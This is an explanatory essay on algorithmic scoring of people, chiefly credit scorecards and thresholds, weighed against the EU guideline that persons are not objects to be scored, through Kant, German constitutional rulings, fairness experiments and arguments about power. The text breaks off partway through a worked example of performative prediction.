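# Algorithmic scoring of people and the principle that persons are not objects to be scored or manipulated

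## How algorithms score people

Algorithmic scoring uses a computer program to give a person a number, rank or label that sums up a trait or predicts what the person will do. Banks use scores to decide who may borrow and at what price. Employers use them to rank job applicants, and some public offices use them to choose which benefit claims and tax returns to inspect. Under the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, people are moral subjects, and nobody may treat them merely as objects to score or manipulate. Whether ordinary scoring breaks that principle depends partly on what a score is and how it is made. Most of the detail below comes from lending because credit scores are the best-documented kind.

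### Scores, profiles and decisions

A score is the number, rank or label given to a person. A profile is the wider set of characteristics that somebody has recorded or inferred about a person, such as age band, spending habits and likely income, and one profile can be used to produce many scores. A classification puts a person into a category. Some categories record a fact, such as the town where someone lives, while a category such as "high risk" is a coarse score, often made by dividing a numerical score at a threshold.

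A decision is what an organisation does with a score. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of European rules on automated decisions, described deciding about someone as taking a stance towards them that is binding enough that the decision-maker is likely to act on it. A credit score of 554 in a file is not yet a decision, but it becomes part of one when a bank refuses a loan because of it. If the bank's software rejects every applicant who scores below 560, the score and the decision are almost the same.

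Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Bygrave divides it into two stages. First, an analyst or a program searches data, typically about many people, for patterns and derives assumptions from them that hold with some probability. An organisation then applies those assumptions to one person, who need not have been in the original data and may have done nothing that the pattern predicts. Bygrave pointed out that the European directive of 1995 directly restricted only the second stage. Very few countries had restricted even that stage before the directive, and the vast majority of data protection laws had no rules specifically about making profiles.

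### Building a credit score

The builder of a credit score starts with records of people who applied for credit some years ago, including what the lender knew about them when they applied and whether they later paid. Someone must also define what counts as not paying. Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) used another definition for 136,683 real loans. It counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and had never run more than 30 days late. A loan was bad if it had run 60 or more days late in its first 18 months or the lender had written it off, so a borrower whose longest delay was 45 days could fit neither label.

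These records show how the people a lender accepted behaved, but not how the people it refused would have behaved. Model builders estimate the missing outcomes, a step called reject inference. One method in Siddiqi's textbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) finds the past borrowers who most resemble a refused applicant. If seven of the nearest ten paid and three did not, the applicant enters the data as 30 percent bad. Siddiqi also gives a rule of thumb for checking the result. Where earlier lending was sound and the approval rate high, the refused group should come out at least three or four times as bad as the accepted group. A score can therefore be based partly on estimated outcomes for loans that were never made, checked against what lenders already expected.

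Next the builder divides each characteristic into groups and measures how strongly belonging to each group predicts repayment. The usual measure, the weight of evidence, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the group's share of all good payers to its share of all bad payers. A weight of zero means that belonging to the group does not help predict whether someone will pay. In Siddiqi's example for age, applicants between 18 and 22 have a weight of about −1.08, so their share of the good payers is roughly a third of their share of the bad payers. Applicants over 44 have a weight of about 1.66. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that builders usually leave out race and gender because lenders are generally not allowed to use them.

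A logistic regression then combines the characteristics. It is a formula in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment equals a constant plus a weighted sum:

ln(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the weight of evidence for the group the person falls into. A computer calculates the constant a and the coefficients b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The formula then gives the estimated odds of repayment for a new applicant. Odds of 10 to 1 mean that ten people repay for each one who defaults, a default risk of 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent.

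The last step turns odds into points, purely for convenience. Siddiqi's worked example sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1 and lets every 20 points double the odds. Those two choices fix the rest. The multiplier is 20 ÷ ln 2, or 28.85, and the constant is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or 487.1, which gives:

score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

| Odds of repayment | Score | Default risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 620 | 1.0% |
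| 50 to 1 | 600 | 2.0% |
| 25 to 1 | 580 | 3.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 554 | 9.1% |
| 5 to 1 | 534 | 16.7% |

The same difference in credit score can correspond to different changes in default risk. The risk is one percentage point lower at 620 than at 600, but more than seven percentage points lower at 554 than at 534.

A score also means little without its scale. A score of 650 would mean odds of about 283 to 1 on Siddiqi's scale. Sinay and colleagues found odds of about 4.7 to 1 around 650 on the credit bureau score in their data. *Constant Dollars at Risk*, a guide for lenders from the credit bureau Experian, shows 14.1 good accounts for every bad one between 648 and 662 on VantageScore 3, a widely used American score. The difference comes partly from the scale and partly from the borrowers and the definition of "bad".

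Because the formula is a sum, the builder can also give each characteristic its own points. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this as the historical form of a scorecard, simple enough to add up by hand. Separate points also let a lender give reasons for a refusal, which American law requires. One applicant in Siddiqi's book gets 56 points for age and 68 for the oldest credit account, where 31 is the neutral value for any characteristic. The applicant's lowest scores are 20 for recent credit inquiries, 22 for postal code and 25 for the share of available credit in use, which become the three reasons for refusal. The first and last concern the applicant's own use of credit, while the postal code counts because of how other people who live there have paid.

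Logistic regression had become the standard method of credit scoring by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). The main alternatives, which add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, tend to rank borrowers somewhat better but don't produce a table of points that a regulator or a refused applicant can read.

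### What a threshold does

A threshold is the score at which a person's treatment changes. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures American mortgages, requires a larger down payment from buyers with credit scores below 580. Its parent department, HUD, set this threshold in 2010 in *Mortgagee Letter 10-29*, and it still applies, according to *FHA Loan Requirements for 2026* by Wood, Doyle and Jennings. On a $300,000 house, a buyer with a score of 580 can put down as little as 3.5 percent ($10,500), while a buyer with 579 must put down 10 percent ($30,000). The FHA does not insure loans to buyers with scores below 500.

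The two buyers pose almost the same risk. Experian's chart is for a different score, so it is only a rough guide, but around 580 its bad rate falls from about 22 percent in one band to about 15 percent in the next, or about 0.2 percentage points per point of score. Any threshold treats people just above and just below it differently, even though their risk is similar. A lender can avoid this by changing the price gradually with the score. Many lenders do vary interest rates by score, but usually in bands, so the rate still jumps from one band to the next.

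An organisation sets the threshold to suit its goals, which do not change how likely an applicant is to repay. Siddiqi advises companies that want to cut losses to choose the scorecard that catches the most bad payers, and companies that want to grow to choose the one that turns away the fewest good payers.

Any cutoff produces false positives, people flagged for an outcome that does not occur. (Credit manuals such as Siddiqi's often use the term for the opposite error, a bad payer whom the lender accepts.) The lowest band on Experian's chart, from 300 to 542, has 1.5 good accounts for each bad one. If the chart holds for a lender's applicants, then for every two bad payers the lender avoids by refusing everyone in that band, it also turns away three people who would have paid. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in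 the group being scored. Du Pisanie and colleagues put ordinary default probabilities between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the product. In their example, a business takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5 percent. If the scorecard is accurate, about five will default, but it does not show which customers with the same score will do so.

Some thresholds have recently stopped being public. Fannie Mae, one of the two big government-backed buyers of American mortgages, used to require a credit score of at least 620 for loans submitted through its automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae's *Announcement SEL-2025-09* (2025) removed that minimum for new loan files from 16 November 2025. Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) explains that the system now relies on its own analysis of risk factors. People with low scores may benefit, since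 the score alone no longer rules them out. But the system still separates eligible loans from ineligible ones, and applicants can no longer look up the cutoff.

### Who scores whom

Scoring is most established in lending, where it is still expanding. By July 2026, more than 70 American mortgage lenders had signed up for FICO 10T, a newer version of the country's best-known credit score (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). The federal housing finance regulator wants it in full use by September 2028 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Banks also score people who have not asked for anything. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe marketing scorecards, which estimate who will accept an offer, and collection scorecards, which estimate which customers in arrears will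 pay if pressed.

Other organisations borrowed the method. Insurers use scores to set premiums, and employers use them to sort applicants and sometimes to rate staff. Platforms score drivers, sellers and guests, often from the ratings of other users. Welfare and tax offices score claims and returns to choose which to investigate, and some police forces have ranked people by the predicted risk that they will offend. The consequences may be as minor as missing a brochure because of a low marketing score, or as serious as a family losing its income because of a high fraud score.

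Scoring also draws on a wider range of data than it once did. In 2000 Bygrave expected assessments to rely more and more on data that third parties had already collected, and in much of sub-Saharan Africa lenders now have little other information. Kanziga and colleagues cite 2021 World Bank figures showing that fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda had an account at a financial institution. Digital lenders there increasingly use phone metadata, behaviour in apps and the repayment of earlier small loans to score people who have no credit file. This opens lending to people whom a conventional scorecard could not assess, but it also makes their phone habits part of their creditworthiness. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that researchers have also tried social network data. Using such data brings credit scoring closer to the social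 scoring that EU law bans.

### What language models add

A conventional scorecard needs its information in columns, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from free text. *LendNova* (2026) describes a system that predicts default from the unstructured text of credit records, without the usual step of analysts turning the text into variables. It came within 3.63 percent of an industry model on a standard measure of how well a score ranks good payers above bad ones. A lender might well accept slightly worse prediction in exchange for less preparation.

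A looser approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for a score. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), researchers gave such models a borrower's details and asked for a probability between 0 and 1 that the borrower would repay in full, with a short explanation. The answer looks like the output of a logistic regression, but it isn't based on a lender's records of past borrowers. The first stage of profiling in effect took place during the model's general training, and nobody can easily check which people the pattern came from.

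Language models can also build a profile of a person from conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) ran a model over 240 conversations and obtained an average of nine personal attributes from each. The model's first guess was right for 80.4 percent of demographic and socioeconomic attributes and 74.6 percent of mental health attributes. The conversations were synthetic, and people in them often stated things like age or marital status outright, so the figures include attributes the model read directly as well as those it inferred.

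Personality is a cleaner test because people rarely write down their own score for extraversion. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guessed personality traits from Facebook posts, and the guesses correlated with people's questionnaire answers at 0.29 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between people, so the guesses carry some information about traits nobody disclosed but describe any one person poorly. They may improve with more material, since *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which such unintended disclosures build up over repeated conversations.

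Chatbots may be best at inferring the information that people are least likely to think of as personal data, such as their interests. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot study, reports that about 86 percent of outputs on interests were rated highly for accuracy, compared with 58 percent for current residence. People who never give a chatbot their address may still have given it a fair picture of how they live.

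### Four views of scoring

People who agree on how scoring works still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. The view closest to the 2019 principle is that scoring fails to treat people as persons because it bases decisions about someone on what similar people did. Others see nothing wrong with prediction as such but object to the power that scores give banks, platforms and governments over people who cannot see, contest or escape the scores. Defenders of scoring hold that the realistic alternative is the discretion of loan officers, managers and officials, and that a score is fairer than their hunches and prejudices because it applies one rule to everyone. Supporters of China's social credit system go further and argue that governments should score trustworthiness itself, because people behave better and strangers can deal with each other more safely when a record of conduct follows everyone.

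## The view that scoring fails to treat people as persons

The objection to treating people as objects goes back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. One version of his supreme moral principle, the formula of humanity, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". This translation appears in Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, a book chapter that argues for human dignity as the basis of AI law.

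Kant's principle forbids treating people "simply" as means, or "merely" in other translations. It allows people to use each other as means if each also takes account of the other as someone with purposes of their own. A borrower, for example, uses a bank to buy a house, and the bank uses the borrower to earn interest. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, add a test of consent, which is that nobody could rationally agree to be treated as a mere means or a mere thing. Most loan applicants could agree to a credit score, since lenders who could not tell good risks from bad ones would charge everyone more or lend to fewer people. Secret scoring does worse on this test because people cannot agree to a score they have never heard of.

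Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that can replace it, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. A credit score looks rather like a price, because a lender does not mind which of two strangers with 554 points gets the money. But Kant accepted that skill and diligence at work have a market price, and reliability in paying debts seems to belong with them, so a lender can score that reliability without scoring the person. A score for someone's moral character is harder to defend in this way, because Kant held, in a passage Hanna and Kazim quote at the head of their paper, that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

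### The object formula in German law

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea into a legal test known as the object formula. Under this test, the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

The country's highest court applied the idea to data collection in 1969, in a case about the microcensus, a compulsory survey of 1 percent of the population. A woman in a selected area refused to complete the 60-question form, and the district office fined her 100 marks. She went to the local court, which doubted that the state could force people to give information about their holidays. The survey included questions about who in the household had been away for five days or more, where they had gone, how they had travelled and what kind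 of accommodation they had used.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) held that treating a person as a "mere object of the state" violates dignity. The state may therefore not compel people to let it register and catalogue their entire personality, even for anonymous statistics. But the order upheld survey questions about holidays. The judges reasoned that a holiday is conduct in the outside world, not part of the intimate sphere, and that the statistical office had to make the answers anonymous. They added that everyone must put up with some surveys because governments need them for planning.

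Only part of this reasoning applies to scores. The survey office could remove people's names, but a credit score is useless to a lender unless it belongs to a named person. The survey helped officials plan for the whole country, while a score affects what happens to the person who gave the data. The limited scope of the questions is a better defence of scoring, because a scorecard with a dozen characteristics is nowhere near a catalogue of someone's personality. A lender that scores phone habits and app use comes closer, and so would a company that built profiles from people's conversations with its chatbot. The order does not specify when a collection of harmless facts becomes a catalogue, and the judges returned to the danger of combining data in their 1983 census judgment. The guarantee of dignity also binds the German state directly but private lenders only indirectly.

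### How the 2019 guidelines got their wording

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, describes how the guidelines were drafted. The first theoretical source for the guidelines was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which also advises the Commission. That statement already contained some limits, derived from human dignity, on how algorithms may classify people.

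The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) described dignity as respecting people as individuals "rather than merely as data subjects". This wording was fairly weak, because a data subject in European law is anyone whose personal data somebody processes. The draft was much firmer about governments: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

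More than 500 comments followed. The final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), dated 8 April 2019 on the European Commission's page, strengthened the sentence on dignity. It now said that people should be treated as "moral subjects" and not merely as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The group replaced its flat rejection of government scoring with a passage that listed citizen scoring as a concern but accepted scoring that has a clear justification and uses proportionate and fair measures. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had softened the "red lines" he had helped to draft, including one against state scoring of citizens.

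The group kept the word "merely" from the draft in the final version, and it matters as much there as in Kant. Any university admissions office sifts, sorts and scores applicants. Herding, conditioning and manipulating differ because they steer people while bypassing their judgement. Listing all six verbs together made scoring sound as suspect as manipulation, but the sentence prohibits scoring only when it ignores that people are moral subjects. The group did not explain how to tell when that happens, and because the guidelines are voluntary, no court has had to decide.

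### Three complaints and a perfect score

People who object to scoring on grounds of dignity usually make one or more of three complaints. The first, reduction, is that a person is more than the traits someone has measured. The second, prejudgement, is that an organisation treats people according to what others like them did. The third, voicelessness, is that people cannot answer. Real scores are also sometimes wrong, which is a good reason to object whatever one thinks about dignity. To see which complaints remain without errors, suppose that a credit score were perfect, so that everyone below the threshold would default and everyone above it would repay.

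Reduction needs something more to become an objection, since any measurement leaves most of a person out, even a shoe size. Martha Nussbaum's essay *Objectification* (1995) is the best-known attempt to describe what that might be. She listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- using them as a tool
- denying that they can decide for themselves
- treating them as passive
- treating them as interchangeable with others
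- treating them as something one may damage or break into
- treating them as property
- ignoring their experiences and feelings

A lender that scores an applicant treats them as interchangeable with everyone else who has the same score, though it does not own or damage them. It also ignores their experience when its scorecard counts a missed payment the same whether the borrower was careless or in hospital. Nussbaum thought that most of these ways of treating someone can be harmless in the right setting. In her example, using a partner's stomach as a pillow is fine if the partner doesn't mind and the relationship is otherwise respectful.

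The objection that scoring reduces a person to a number applies mainly when a score is used for more than it measures. A perfect credit score would be enough for a lender who wanted to know only whether an applicant will repay, but it would not include the reason for a default. A commercial bank may not care about the reason, but a public fund for people in hardship probably should. The objection also applies if a landlord or employer treats the score as a measure of character, because even a perfect forecast of repayment doesn't measure character.

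The objection that scoring prejudges people also loses much of its force, because a perfect score turns away nobody who would have repaid. Some people will still feel that a bank should not refuse them because of what strangers did. *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), by the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, offers an account of what is wrong in such cases that does not require anyone to give up statistics. On this account, whoever judges a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has used their autonomy to shape their life, where such evidence is relevant and reasonably available. When the judgement concerns the person's choices, it must also not belittle their capacity to make them.

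The refused applicant from Siddiqi's textbook, who got low points partly for their own use of credit and partly for their postal code, shows how this works. A lender that went by postal code alone, with the applicant's own payment record within reach, would break Eidelson's first condition. A lender that used the postal code along with that record might well meet it, although both lenders would be relying on patterns in other people's behaviour. (Defenders of scoring add that human judgement generalises from other people as well.)

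Eidelson's account would be harder to apply to a score that was based entirely on facts about other people but was never wrong. The applicant's own record could not improve the forecast, so a critic could say that it should reasonably get no weight. Eidelson could answer that respect requires considering a person's own record whether or not it improves the forecast. The critic seems to have the better case for an ordinary loan, where little is at stake except repayment. Eidelson's answer is more persuasive for decisions that also pass judgement on someone, such as a criminal sentence.

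His second condition is less of a problem. A forecast that someone will default does not imply that they are incapable of repaying. People predict with great confidence that an honest friend will return a borrowed book, and they do so because they respect her choices.

Making a score more accurate does not give the person being scored a say in the decision. Even if a loan applicant's score were perfectly accurate, they could still have objections to raise. The forecast is for a particular loan, and the applicant might manage a smaller one or a longer term. They might also argue that the bank should not use postal codes at all, or that three late payments during an illness should not count as a default. German judges have long connected having a say with dignity. In a 1959 decision on the right to a hearing, the Constitutional Court held that a person must not be a mere object of a court's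 decision and must have a say before a court rules on their rights. The philosopher Rae Langton later added silencing to Nussbaum's list of ways to treat a person as an object.

The complaint that people have no voice is therefore the one that remains strongest even if the score is perfectly accurate, and it is also the easiest for a lender to address. The bank can keep its scorecard and give people a way to reply, although whether a human decision or an explanation really provides one is a separate question. A printed letter of refusal from a bank manager could be just as final, so the problem is not unique to algorithms.

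When the pandemic stopped exams in Britain and elsewhere in 2020, algorithms produced school grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen objects that this reduced students to statistics. But an exam would also have turned each student into a grade. The students lost a grade that depended on their own work, and with it the chance to do better than anyone expected. It is more accurate to say that they were prejudged and had no voice than that they were reduced to statistics. In August 2020 the Norwegian data protection authority told the International Baccalaureate Organisation, which runs an international school diploma, that it had not processed grades fairly, accurately or transparently, and asked it to correct them.

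### Whether people feel reduced to a number

In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) had 19 people from a small British city each read 15 invented cases of algorithmic decisions and think aloud about them in a laboratory. Every case ended badly for someone, for example with a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account. The phrase in the title came from one participant, who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability. Another thought it unfair to compare a man with other people, since "he isn't the same person". Others accepted the same kind of reasoning. One understood why an insurer would deny a young man its cheapest rate, because young men have more accidents.

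The researchers then ran two online experiments to compare ways of explaining a decision. Some explanations described a similar past customer. A driver named Sarah learned that Claire, who was about her age and drove much as she did, had had an accident within a year. Others gave a change that would have produced a better result, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. The 65 people who saw several explanations of the same decision consistently rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar customer. The difference largely disappeared among the 325 people who saw only one style throughout. This fits the complaint of prejudgement rather well, since people dislike it when a stranger's record counts against someone, though they may not notice unless they have something to compare it with.

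Binns and colleagues did not include decisions made by humans, so their results cannot show that algorithms make people feel more reduced than managers or bank staff do. They also measured little about voicelessness, because they dropped a question about whether people could express their views to an automated system after people in early tests found it hard to make sense of.

In five experiments on personnel decisions, reported in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked participants to rate the fairness of a process from 1 to 7. The descriptions of the process differed mainly in whether an algorithm or people made the decision. The table gives the difference between the two average ratings in standard deviations (d). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

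| Participants | What they judged | Fairness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 199 online workers | Promotions or layoffs | 4.21 for an algorithm, 4.92 for managers (d = 0.50) |
| 1,654 university employees | A possible new personnel process | 3.35 for an algorithm, 3.52 for a team (d = 0.11) |
| 189 online workers | Bonuses | Lower when an algorithm mainly decided (d = 0.47) |
| 197 students | A performance review | 3.87 for an algorithm, 4.35 for a manager (d = 0.39) |
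| 213 students | An interview they expected to record | No overall difference |

The experiment on performance reviews comes closest to measuring this feeling. Students imagined going through a review and rated three statements about whether it would "just reduce me to a number", recognize their qualitative attributes, and lose information about them. The average was 4.80 for an algorithm and 4.03 for a manager, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations and almost twice the difference in fairness ratings. Both reviewers had the same material, including a video in which employees could explain their achievements and put their figures in context, so having some say did not stop students from expecting to feel reduced to a number. But the manager's average was about the middle of the scale, so the students expected an ordinary human review to be somewhat reductive too.

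The online workers who judged promotions and layoffs guessed that the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did (7.46 versus 5.98). But they also thought that it gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude, and this belief partly explained the lower fairness ratings.

The university experiment is the most realistic test of employees' attitudes, because the participants knew that changes in personnel practice were coming. Perceived fairness was only 0.11 standard deviations lower for the algorithm than for the human team. Newman and colleagues varied the criteria in this experiment too. Some employees read about a process that considered profitability, hours worked and completed projects, and others about one that considered leadership, attitudes and potential for growth. Perceived fairness was 0.18 standard deviations lower with the first set of criteria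 than with the second. Employees seem to have minded being measured by numbers at least as much as the use of a machine. Both effects are small, though, and only about 16 percent of the staff took part, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

The students who expected a real interview gave the algorithm and the human similar ratings when they knew little about the process. Being told what the evaluator would look for, such as the content of answers and tone of voice, raised ratings of the human but not of the algorithm. An employer that publishes its criteria may therefore gain less trust in its software than it hopes.

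### Later studies

Other research has found the same preference in recruitment. In four online studies by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, people in the role of applicants saw selection by an algorithm as less fair than selection by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped the humans decide. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, by Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), looked at people with more experience of such systems, following 223 employees aged 45 or over at 12 Chinese financial firms. Those who felt more strongly that algorithms evaluated their work were more likely to feel a month later that their employer treated them as instruments. Those who felt this way were less satisfied with their jobs after another month. The link was weaker among people with proactive personalities, who tend to take the initiative at work.

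This was a survey, so it cannot establish that algorithmic evaluation causes employees to feel like instruments. Employees who already feel that way may pay more attention to the software that rates them, and the researchers measured the feeling only after asking about the software. Everyone who finished the study was an older financial worker, and 177 of the 400 people who began were not in the final sample.

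Interviews show applicants' lack of a voice more clearly. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers described almost instant rejections as dehumanising. One said that an applicant is "gone in a second", perhaps for not using a certain word often enough. Another doubted that many blind applicants ever reach a human at the company. They complained partly about accuracy, because they suspected that the software penalised the layout of their documents, but they were also upset that they had no chance to point this out. The interviewees usually could not see why an employer had rejected them, so the interviews are better evidence of how rejection feels than of what the software did.

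Scoring may also change how people behave before anyone has judged them. The University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* summarises 12 studies with 13,342 participants, including real job applicants. People presented themselves differently when they believed that AI would assess them. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), they tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they thought AI gave this the most weight. The studies did not measure whether people felt reduced, and applicants have always tried to guess what interviewers want. Even so, the result adds to the complaint that scoring reduces people, because if they hide whatever they think a score will leave out, the score can describe them less well than if they had not known about it.

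The experiments cannot settle whether scoring wrongs anyone. In most of them, participants judged imaginary cases. People can also feel reduced by fair treatment, or feel nothing when someone secretly treats them as an object. The experiments do show that the complaints are widespread outside philosophy, and that people care which aspects of themselves a score counts.

### Objections to the appeal to dignity

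Critics doubt that "dignity" has a clear enough meaning to support this view. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. Writers have used it to argue both for and against care robots for old people. The paper also finds a puzzle in the claim that AI violates dignity. If dignity is a worth that every human being has unconditionally, no machine can take it away. If it is a kind of social standing, people can lose it, but anyone making the claim must then explain what harm AI does to that standing. Rueda and colleagues think the word is often a slogan or a substitute for more specific concerns such as equality, autonomy or objectification.

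Hanna and Kazim try to refute people who deny that dignity exists. They ask whether such a sceptic would consent to being beheaded merely because of their skin colour or religion. The sceptic will refuse, and Hanna and Kazim argue that any sincere reason for refusing appeals to the sceptic's own dignity. But a sceptic can refuse because they want to stay alive, which is a good reason that doesn't depend on a special human worth. Even if the argument proved that dignity exists, it would not show whether a credit score violates it.

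Ulgen gives a more useful reply by separating dignity into two parts. The first is the status of human beings as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and the second is respectful treatment, meaning that technology should not diminish those abilities. This distinction solves the puzzle about violation, because people can keep their status even when others fail to respect it. Rueda and colleagues themselves suggest that critics of AI most likely mean something like this. Ulgen's account does not specify which treatment is respectful, but most moral principles are similarly unspecific until someone applies them.

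Supporters of the view can also accept the advice to use more concrete arguments. They can object to reduction, prejudgement and voicelessness without using the word "dignity", and each complaint has a different remedy. A lender can stop others from using its scores for unrelated purposes, give more weight to an applicant's own record, and let people reply. However, the three complaints then lose the absolute force that lawyers attach to dignity, so a lender may weigh them against the benefits of scoring.

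A further objection comes from the German Constitutional Court itself. In 1970 it ruled on a constitutional amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned and replaced court review with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The majority conceded that the object formula can only indicate the direction in which to look for violations. They observed that people are often mere objects of the law, because they have to obey it whatever their interests. A taxpayer who has to pay a bill is one example. If the formula applied literally, most government and most scoring would violate dignity.

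The majority replaced the literal reading with a narrower test. Treatment violates dignity if it calls into question, as a matter of principle, that the person is a subject, or if it shows arbitrary contempt for their worth. A refused loan would not normally meet this test, particularly if the bank gives reasons and considers a reply. A compulsory catalogue of someone's entire personality still could. But the majority also largely upheld the telephone tapping, even though it was secret, so people could not object to it, and they had no access to a court. Three judges dissented because they thought this did make people into objects of state power. The decision is therefore a problem for anyone who argues that scoring violates dignity by giving people no say, which is the objection that still applies most strongly when a score is perfectly accurate.

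## The view that the wrong lies in the power scoring gives

Some critics of scoring object only to the power that a score gives whoever uses it, not to measuring people. They think that even an accurate score, respectfully given, can wrong a person, and that a crude score does little harm if nobody acts on it.

### The 1983 census judgment

West Germany planned a compulsory census for 1983, with questions about religion, education, work, commuting and rent. Before it began, several groups of citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) allowed the questions, on condition that parliament added safeguards. But it struck down the rules that let officials check the answers against local population registers and pass individual records, even without names, to other authorities.

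The judges started from a computer's ability to keep facts about a person forever, find them within seconds and combine them with facts from elsewhere. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan their lives. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home and so give up a constitutional right. The judges thought this would also harm democracy, which depends on citizens taking part.

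The Federal Constitutional Court derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide, in principle, who may have and use their personal data. The state can override it for an important public interest, but only under a clear and proportionate law. A law that makes people hand over data under their own names must say what the data is for, and officials may not use it for anything else. The court added that no data is insignificant any longer, since its importance depends on what someone can combine it with. A postal code, for example, seems trivial but can lower a person's credit score.

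The judges cited no study of people who had stayed away from demonstrations. They reasoned from what a worried person would probably do.

### Power that nobody has to use

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, raised a similar concern about American companies, which score people as borrowers, employees, tenants and customers, mostly in secret. Even in lending, where the law was strictest, it covered people's credit histories but not how companies turned them into scores. They feared that secret formulas could "launder biased and arbitrary data into powerfully stigmatizing scores". Drawing on the American tradition of due process, they argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that people should have a real chance to challenge decisions based on them. Zarsky's response, *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, summed up the situation they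 feared as one in which a small, powerful group makes crucial decisions about much of the public.

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue more broadly in *The ordinal society* (2024) that predictions about people now structure their chances in life. Bonnamy, reviewing the book in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, describes its central thesis as being that constant measurement and ranking organise economic and social life. If that is right, a low score matters more than any single refusal, because the same person is likely to rank low with the next lender, landlord or insurer too.

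Republican political philosophy, which draws on the tradition of the Roman republic, offers an explanation of why such power might be wrong in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will and nothing forces them to consider the other's interests. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an order, the slave is unfree because everything depends on the master's continuing kindness. A driver whose app could cut off her income tomorrow is in a much milder version of the same position, even if it never does.

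This differs from the argument in the census judgment, where the judges feared that people would change their behaviour, which researchers can look for. Domination is supposed to be wrong even if nobody behaves differently, so a finding that people ignore their scores would not refute the complaint.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, reply that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else, and this usually does not matter. The reply is somewhat persuasive against the broadest version of the complaint, but less so against scoring by platforms, where interference is fairly common. Fourcade and Healy's picture raises a different problem for Pettit, because if hundreds of companies each make small decisions with similar scores, a person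 may have few options left even though no one company has much power over them.

### When a score makes itself true

A score can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. This influence can also make a prediction false, as when an app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

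Suppose a borrower would default with a probability of 4 percent at the lender's lowest rate. The lender raises the rate in line with the borrower's risk score, s, and each percentage point of score adds half a point of real risk:

actual default risk = 0.04 + 0.5s

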